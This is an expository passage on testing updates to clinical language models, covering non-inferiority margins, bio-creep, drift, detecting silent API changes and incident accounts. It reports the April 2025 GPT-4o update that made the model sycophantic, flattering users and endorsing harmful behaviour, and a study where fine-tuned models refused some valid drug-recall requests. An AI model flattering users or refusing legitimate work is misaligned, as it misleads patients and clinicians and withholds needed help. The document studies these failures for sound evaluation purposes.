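An average is a poor guide to errors that might kill someone. A tester may instead run cases that could trigger such an error, for example recommending a drug to which the patient is allergic, and require that none fails. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for the error rate:

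$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

An update with no failures in 300 test cases could still have an error rate of about 1%. At a hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a month, that rate would mean about 100 dangerous errors a month. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. An update with an error rate of 1 in 500 would get through 300 cases without a failure more than half the time.

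Running 100 cases three times does not give 300 independent cases, and neither does filling 30 templates with different patient names. A tester can find dangerous errors faster by choosing cases where such errors are most likely, but the resulting error rate will apply to those cases and not to ordinary work.

### Bio-creep

A hospital can test every update properly and still end up with a much worse model. Suppose five updates each lose 1.5 points, and the hospital's tests are large enough to measure each loss almost exactly:

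| Version | Accuracy | Loss from previous version | Loss from original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 80.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 78.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Update 2 | 77.0% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Update 3 | 75.5% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Update 4 | 74.0% | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Update 5 | 72.5% | 1.5 | 7.5 |

Every update passes a 2-point margin against the version before it, but together the updates lose 7.5 points. Update 2 would already fail if it were compared with the original. OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern on clinicians' questions between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3.

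A smaller test gives some protection if the hospital uses the full non-inferiority rule. With 2,900 questions, an update that loses 1.5 points has about a 1 in 8 chance of passing. If the hospital ignores the interval and accepts any measured loss below 2 points, the same update has a nearly 80% chance of passing.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several ways of approving updates to diagnostic software. An update was acceptable if its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identified) and specificity (the share of healthy people it cleared) were each no more than 5 points worse, and at least one was better. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between them. In another, updates improved at first and then went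 through alternating periods of decline and improvement. In a third, the developer kept retraining the software on more data, so it generally got better. The results for sensitivity were:

| Approval policy | Final, steady decline | Final, alternating periods | Average over time, steady improvement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Accept every update | — | 71.1% | 92.2% |
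| Compare with latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions, limiting total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In a simulation where classifier updates were getting worse, sensitivity fell by about 7 points over roughly nine approved updates when each was compared only with the latest version. Foundation models change often enough for a hospital to face nine updates within two years. However, the classifiers were simulated and the developer had 200 chances to submit a worse one, so the results show how bio-creep works but don't measure how often it happens in language models.

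One remedy is to judge every update against a fixed reference version. This worked when updates were getting worse, but it did badly when the software had first improved, because a later version could lose nearly all of that improvement and still be acceptable compared with the original. The hospital can avoid this by replacing the reference whenever a new version proves clearly better, and otherwise leaving it unchanged.

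The policy in the table's last row compares each update with every version approved so far. It also shares a limited allowance for wrong approvals among the tests in any 15-round period. It did well in both kinds of decline, but it was slower to approve good updates when the software was steadily improving. Feng, Emerson and Simon acknowledged that neither this policy nor a variant they tested could limit errors indefinitely without greatly reducing average performance. They suggested that experts might review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

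A fixed reference is harder to keep when a supplier retires the old model. The hospital can save the old version's graded answers to compare with later versions, but it cannot get the old version's answers to questions it writes afterwards. Old questions also become outdated as patients and guidelines change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier safeguards against bio-creep work only if the distribution of the data stays the same.

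In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) propose a way to separate these effects (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026). They measure a model's improvement on current data, the change in performance due to the data alone, and the knowledge the model keeps from one modification to the next. In their simulations, models learned and retained knowledge steadily when the patient population changed gradually, but when it changed quickly, learning more meant retaining less.

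### Reusing a test

A test also becomes less reliable each time someone uses its results to change the model. If a hospital rewrites its prompt after every failure and reruns the same questions, it will eventually find a prompt that does well on those questions, whether or not it works well for patients. A vendor can fit its product to the test in the same way if it learns which questions the product failed.

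Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who made 50 changes to a model that was already as good as possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tested each one on the same 100 cases, with a 10% error rate per test, and learned only whether it had passed. At least one change passed in 75% of simulations. By the end, the model appeared better in testing, although on average it had become worse.

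The risk of releasing a harmful update grows with the number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 candidates whose losses were all slightly beyond the limit. When they accepted any candidate that passed on the same test data, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% when they adjusted the threshold for the number tried.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found the same problem with real data and conventional prediction models. When a tester chose the best candidate and judged it on the same data, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on new data. Among gains of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Sunaryono's remedy splits the data into three parts, chooses a candidate on two of them and judges it on the third, then repeats this with the parts swapped. It accepts an update only if the lower limit of the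 estimated gain exceeds a margin. With this method, 1.7% or less of the accepted updates brought no improvement.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues keep a single test set, reveal only whether each change passed, and make the passing threshold stricter to correct for repeated use. The simplest correction allows for every possible sequence of passes and failures, of which there are thousands after 15 tests. In a simulation where most changes were beneficial, it approved only two of 15 on average. Their better methods, which carry unused error allowance forward when a change passes and account for the similarity between successive versions, approved about five.

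A hospital can avoid most of these calculations by tuning its prompts on one set of questions and keeping another set sealed until the final decision. Clinicians must then write new questions whenever the vendor or the hospital's own team has learned too much about the sealed ones.

### Who should choose the margin

Drug trials offer limited guidance on how large a margin should be, despite their long use of the method. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* found no consensus on the best way to set one. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* examined 114 trials and found a justification for the margin in only 62. Thirty had used clinicians' judgement and 20 had used patients'.

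Regulators usually recommend setting the margin by starting from evidence of how much the existing treatment helps. By the same principle, a hospital's margin should not exceed the benefit of its current tool. Suppose clinicians find 76% of the important facts in a patient's notes without the tool and 80% with it. A 5-point margin would let the hospital accept a version with which clinicians find only 75%, fewer than they would find without the tool.

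Below that limit, the choice of margin depends on how much harm the errors would cause. For a tool that writes 20,000 summaries a month, a 2-point margin allows up to 400 more faulty summaries each month. That increase may be acceptable in exchange for a faster or safer model if most of the faults are clumsy wording, but it is not if most are omitted allergies.

The size of the test can also influence the choice of margin, which is harder to defend. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of automated decision models, uses a 2-point margin partly because its paired comparisons could not support a smaller one. It recommends a smaller margin when a wrong action is much worse than a human review. But with 11% of marks changing, a half-point margin would require about 46,000 questions. A hospital that cannot run a test that large would do better to limit the new version to safer tasks,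 or have a person check its output, than to widen the margin until the update passes.

The clinicians who use the tool and the patients who would be affected by its errors are best placed to set the margin, with a statistician to work out how large a test it requires. The vendor should not set it, because a wide margin makes its product easier to approve. The clinicians and patients also need to agree on the margin before anyone sees the results. If the vendor is about to retire the old version, they should decide in advance what happens if the new one fails, since the hospital may then have to choose between a model it could not approve and no tool at all.

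## Performance drift and unannounced changes in systems in use

A clinical language model that passed its test when the hospital adopted it may do worse a year later. Researchers call a change in performance over time drift, and it has three main causes. The supplier may have changed the model or the software around it. The patients or the way staff record their care may have changed. Or medical knowledge may have advanced, so that an answer that was right on the day of the test is now wrong.

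A hospital can often tell whether the model, the patients or records, or medical knowledge has changed by saving the exact text of some old cases and rerunning the model on them. If the answers change by more than the usual variation between runs, something in the model or its software has changed. If the answers stay the same while staff report more errors on current patients, a change in the patients or records is the more likely cause. If the answers stay the same but a clinician using today's guidelines marks some of them wrong, medical knowledge has changed.

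### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence on the first cause. The study compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. OpenAI offered these versions as dated snapshots, so the study did not uncover an unannounced change.

Between the March and June versions of GPT-4, accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of answers changed. These figures imply that between 4.2% and 8.2% of all questions were negative flips, meaning the March version got them right and the June version got them wrong. That is roughly 5% to 9% of the questions the March version got right. Some of the changes were probably noise. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, the March version gave different answers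 to 2.8% of them and the June version to 7.0%.

The mathematics results were far more dramatic. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what a coin toss would score. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, and the June version wrote four, usually just "[No]". A second task was to count "happy numbers", which reach 1 if you repeatedly replace the number with the sum of its squared digits. The researchers also ran both tasks without asking for any working:

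| Task | March, answer only | March, step by step | June, answer only | June, step by step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prime or composite | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers | 27.0% | 83.6% | 32.0% | 35.2% |

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to an early draft of the study. They distinguished a model's capability, which it acquires in pre-training, from its behaviour, which fine-tuning can alter cheaply and often. The draft had tested the model only on prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, neither version could tell primes from composites, and the update had only changed the model's usual guess.

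Chen and colleagues' later version used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell. The two results are compatible because the composites differed. Narayanan and Kapoor chose products of two primes with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognise. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so more than half would have been even. The March version scored above the 50% that always answering "prime" would have earned, so it could evidently reject many of these easier composites.

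The objection is still largely right about capability. When the prompt did not ask for working, the two versions were much closer, and the June version was slightly better at happy numbers. Most of the loss therefore came from the June version not writing out its steps. The coding results fit a similar explanation. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of its programs passed, compared with 52% for the March version.

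A hospital whose prompts have stopped working has lost the use of the tool whether or not the model has lost any capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. When asked to put a yes or no answer in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, mainly because it had begun to capitalise the word. A program that searched replies for "[yes]" would then find almost nothing. A new prompt might restore the format, just as it can draw out knowledge the model withholds.

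The draft they criticised had no medical questions, so their objection doesn't settle the medical result either. GPT-4's exam answers also became much shorter, so some of the 4-point fall may be due to omitted reasoning steps. A hospital can't assume that fine-tuning preserves a model's knowledge, because Harmon and colleagues later found that instruction tuning made models lose some factual knowledge. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

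*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) lists several newer studies of this kind. In the most relevant one, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single model name that OpenAI can redirect to a new version. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. This is closer to the situation hospitals fear than the 2023 comparison is, because the model name stayed the same. However, the study measured conversational behaviour, so it does not show whether medical accuracy also changed.

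### The Epic sepsis model

The longest record of drift in hospitals comes from risk scores, an older kind of tool. In 2018, Epic released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

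That was substantially worse than Epic's own figures, and Epic disputed the study. Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The result is good evidence that a supplier's accuracy figure may not hold at a particular hospital, but it is poor evidence of drift because the model may have been no better at Michigan on its first day. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later tests of the same version elsewhere produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

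The COVID-19 pandemic then abruptly changed the patient population. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.

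Some of this rise was to be expected, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But if the only change had been that healthier patients left, the same 953 alerts among fewer patients would have produced a rate of just 14%. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even a correct alert could mislead, because the hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis and COVID-19 is a viral disease.

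Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, most alerts were still false, and only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

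The score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, three years after its replacement came out.

### Calibration drift

A model can keep ranking patients correctly by risk while its risk estimates become wrong. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual ones. For example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the event. Davis and colleagues built several models to predict acute kidney injury, using 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, and tested them on later patients, up to 2012. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* recounts that the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, stayed near 0.75, but every model increasingly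 overestimated the risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

If a model had kept predicting an average risk of 7.7%, it would have overstated the risk by about a quarter. Multiplying every patient's predicted risk by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so the AUC would not change. But a rule to treat anyone with a predicted risk above 10% would now include patients whose true risk was only 8%.

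*Validation is not enough*, a study of several clinical AI systems in use, found that calibration consistently worsened earlier and more than AUC, which often remained acceptable for long periods. The worsening was more strongly associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in which measurements were available than with changes in the patients. These are associations, but they suggest that hospitals should monitor changes in their records at least as closely as changes in their patients.

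Much of this applies to language models. A new note template might move allergies to a section that a summary tool handles badly, and results that a laboratory system sends late will be missing from the summary. A count of outputs can also give early warning, as the alert count did in 2020. If a tool that sorts patients' messages marked 9% as urgent last month and 21% this month, someone should read a sample that day.

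Calibration applies less directly to clinical language models, because most of them write text and don't report a risk. The main difference is that a risk score installed at a hospital stays the same until someone replaces it, whereas a hosted language model can change in the same month as the patient mix. The frozen cases are therefore more important for a language model than they were for the sepsis score.

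### When medical knowledge moves on

The third kind of drift affects even a model that never changes, and it affects pinned versions most. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 questions on which reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, changed their verdict. For example, a 2011 Cochrane review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 update found that they may, though the benefit may be small.

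When eight language models labelled claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, they gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among three labels would give it 33% of the time, so the figure alone is weak evidence that the models had memorised old reviews. Vladika and colleagues found better evidence in the training data of OLMo, a fully public model, where older reviews appeared more often than recent ones. In a larger set of 16,501 questions, the models also did worse on reviews published after 2016.

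Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, designed a test to distinguish outdated knowledge from guessing. Each of their 721 questions offered the current guideline's advice, the superseded advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the superseded advice 15.1% and the two wrong answers together 2.9%. Random errors would have fallen on the two wrong answers about twice as often as on the superseded advice, so GPT-5 had evidently learned the superseded advice and was repeating it.

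The newer GPT-5 chose the current advice slightly less often than GPT-4.1, which did so 71.1% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. This is probably because recent guidelines have had less time to be quoted across the web. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model with a 2025 cutoff knows the guidelines of 2024. Search tools changed accuracy by between −3% and +14%, so they are only a partial remedy.

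Two other tests cover the same problem. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) scored seven models on whether they endorsed current advice and rejected outdated advice in 4,290 invented scenarios. The second-best model scored only 0.61 out of 1 overall. The outdated advice was artificial, as Guan and colleagues point out, so the score may not reflect how models handle advice that doctors once followed. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests each model on 1,709 real guideline changes under three conditions: from memory, with only the old guideline, and with the full evidence. A hospital creates the second condition when it forgets to update the document library behind a retrieval tool.

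An outdated answer key can also distort the hospital's own test. If a guideline has changed but the key has not, the test will count a new version's current advice as a negative flip. Clinicians need to date every answer in the key and review it when the guideline changes, so that the test does not favour models that give outdated advice.

### Detecting an unannounced change from outside

The simplest check is to send the same prompts to the model on a schedule and compare the answers with earlier ones. McKinney and colleagues advise sending each prompt in a fresh session so that one case cannot influence the next. A hospital that can access the model only through a finished product can run the records of fictional patients through that product.

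Grading many answers every day soon becomes expensive. One public project tested five models on a general benchmark four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-positive rate will raise about 18 a year even if the model never changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this by accumulating evidence across rounds of testing, using a statistic that remains valid however often the tester checks it.

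Researchers have found cheaper checks that need no grading, because they ask only whether the answers come from the same distribution as before. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect a batch of answers from a reference model and another from the service under test. They compare answers to the same prompt in pairs and count the positions at which both have the same token. Their statistic is

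$$\text{difference}=\overline{k}_{\text{old,old}}+\overline{k}_{\text{new,new}}-2\,\overline{k}_{\text{old,new}}$$

Each *k* is the average match between two answers, either from the same batch or from different ones. Suppose two answers from the same batch match at 30 of 50 positions on average. If the model has not changed, answers from different batches should also match at about 30 positions, which makes the difference about 30 + 30 − (2 × 30) = 0. If they match at only 24, the difference is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12. To see whether chance could explain a value that large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two batches many times and recalculates the difference each time.

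With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text, 77.4% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

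Some services also report the probability of each token, which contains much more information than the token itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary a little from one request to the next, so the method compares averages over many requests. The researchers compared three methods on 290 slightly altered copies of small open-weight models. Here the AUC is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one:

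| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The first and third methods are too close in accuracy to rank, but they differ enormously in cost. Model Equality Testing did worse here than in the study that introduced it because many of these changes were tiny, some as small as one step of fine-tuning.

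Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They found none in the 19 services run by OpenAI, but found two among the four run by Microsoft's Azure, including one to GPT-4o. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so the Azure results do not contradict Microsoft's promise to keep weights fixed. Nobody confirmed the changes. Of the providers the researchers asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly.

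*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in models whose services do not report token probabilities. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reported them. The method searches for prompts where two words are almost exactly equally likely to come first in the model's response. With the temperature at zero, an unchanged model will keep returning sometimes one word and sometimes the other, but even a slight change to the weights usually makes it return the same one every time.

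The method sends each of five such prompts three times. If the model is still equally likely to give either of two replies, the chance that all three replies to one prompt will match is 1 in 4, and the chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000. The method achieved an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks, while the closest text-only rival cost $67 and reached 0.88. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model, a change confirmed in its public log.

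A wider search found suitable prompts for only 78% of the services, and the method works best at zero temperature, which Anthropic's newest interface no longer accepts. Both of these cheap methods check only the start of the reply, so they might miss a provider's change that makes the model stop writing sooner and omit the last line of a discharge summary.

None of these methods can show whether a change matters to patients. One step of fine-tuning may trigger an alarm without making any dose incorrect. The methods are best used to decide when to test further. A hospital can run a check every hour for a few dollars a year and, when an alarm occurs, rerun its frozen clinical cases and have someone grade the answers.

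### Why patient outcomes are a poor alarm

Monitoring patient outcomes fits the tool's purpose of helping patients, but outcomes take time. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts 30-day survival, whose errors cannot be detected for a month. It suggests also checking how well the model predicts five-day survival, as an early warning.

Rare harms take far longer to detect. Suppose a faulty update to a summary tool raised the share of patients with a serious drug reaction from 1.0% to 1.1%. To have a 90% chance of picking up the rise, a hospital would need data on about 218,000 patients before the update and as many after it. At 20,000 patients a month, that would take about 11 months for each version, and the supplier might well have replaced the model again by then.

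Clinicians also change the outcomes by acting on the tool's output. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call these actions confounding medical interventions. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have deteriorated, and prompt treatment saves 20 of them. The records will show 20 correct warnings and 80 false ones, so the tool looks half as accurate as it was. A model retrained on those records would underestimate the risk to such patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that estimate a patient's outcome under a stated treatment, which avoids this problem but requires reliable data on which treatments patients received and why.

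The bias can also inflate a model's measured performance. The second Epic study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, and the patient then counts as a case that the model predicted correctly. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests the effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

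Language model errors affect patient outcomes even less directly. If a summary omits a penicillin allergy and a pharmacist catches the mistake, the patient is unharmed and the error does not appear in the outcome data. Counting staff corrections to AI drafts would capture the error the same day. But corrections also become rarer when staff stop reading the drafts closely, so someone still needs to check a random sample of drafts against the full record.

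## Incident reports on faulty updates

When an update visibly goes wrong, its developer sometimes publishes an account of the failure. These accounts often describe the tests that the update passed before release, which outsiders can rarely learn about any other way. The most detailed accounts concern general chatbots and coding tools, but hospitals also use the models behind those products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

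On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The rollout finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, so some users had the faulty version for up to five days.

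According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. In another experiment, it applauded acute psychotic episodes, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. These examples illustrate the fault but don't show how much the update contributed to it, since the previous version might sometimes have given similar replies.

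OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, published on May 2, explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

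OpenAI did not publish the weights of its signals, but invented numbers show how such a combination can fail. Suppose an answer that corrects the user scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on signals that favour agreement, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the signals that favour agreement carry 20% of the weight, the correction scores higher, at 7.4 against 6.6. If they carry 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.2 against 6.8. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would put the flattering answer ahead. A vendor that changes a prompt and a retrieval component in the same month faces the same risk if it tests them only one at a time.

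The update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

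OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved. A hospital would make the same mistake if its vendor tuned a drafting tool to raise the share of drafts that clinicians accept, and the hospital then judged the new version by that share.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. But testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out well, and OpenAI did not report how often that happens. Blocking every update that testers doubt could hold back good ones. A more practical response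 is to ask the testers for examples and turn those into a specific test before release.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a launch even when user trials look good. It planned an earlier trial with volunteers for some updates. It admitted that it had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and promised to describe the known limitations of future updates. It described GPT-5.3 Instant's losses on health, but its next three major system cards had no such breakdown.

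### Illogical drug requests

Neither of OpenAI's accounts measures the effect on medical answers. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the same tendency in medicine, using older models, including the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They chose 50 drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name. In earlier tests, the models had matched these names almost perfectly. They then asked each model for a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and to take the generic instead. For example, a letter might warn people against Tylenol and recommend acetaminophen, which is the same drug.

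The three OpenAI models wrote the letter every time. When the prompt added that the model could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 refused 32. Refusals rose further when the prompt also told the model to recall how the two names were related:

| Model | Refused, plain request | Refused, with both hints |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
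| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 3 of 50 | at least 33 of 50 |

With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug, so they already had the knowledge. The smaller Llama model gave no correct reason for 33 of its refusals, so a test that only counts refusals would overrate it. The second hint is hard to use in practice because someone has to know in advance which fact the model should recall.

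Chen and colleagues next fine-tuned two of the models on 300 examples of good responses to such requests, then tested them on 100 new, similar requests about cancer drugs. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and the smaller Llama model's from 30 to 99. Scores on ten general and medical tests, including US licensing exams, barely changed. A hospital that relied on exam scores would have missed this improvement, and would probably also miss an update that made a model as sycophantic as before.

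The fine-tuning made the models refuse some valid requests. Of 20 valid requests, half of them based on real drug safety recalls, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals, but that seems generous. Even GPT-4o-mini's 5 refusals out of 20 are a high rate, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. A pharmacist drafting a notice about a genuine recall needs the model to comply, so a test for sycophancy should include valid requests that closely resemble the illogical ones.

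### Three faults in the serving software

Answers can also get worse when a developer does not intend to change the model. In August 2025, users began complaining about Anthropic's Claude, and some suspected that the company had quietly altered its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic blamed three separate faults in the software and machines that run the models.

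The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were configured for much longer inputs (McAllister, 2025, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*). From August 5, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests (InfoQ, 2025, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*).

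The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third fault affected how the software selects each token. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find these faster, and a compiler fault sometimes made that method discard the most likely token.

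A clinician would notice Thai characters in a discharge summary, but the third fault could produce an error that looks plausible. Suppose a model is writing a dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and gives "micrograms" a probability of 98% and "milligrams" 1%. If the software discards "micrograms", the model may write "milligrams" instead, making the dose a thousand times too large. Anthropic reported no such case.

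Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes one wrong token in a long calculation may correct itself and still reach the right answer. The first fault was also initially too rare for an ordinary test to detect. It misrouted 0.8% of requests, so a test of 1,000 questions would include about eight misrouted requests, and the score would fall by at most about 0.8 percentage points.

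Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The complaints were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different machines. When complaints rose on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic fixed the routing for most requests on September 4, a month after the fault began. Its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping it find two of the three faults.

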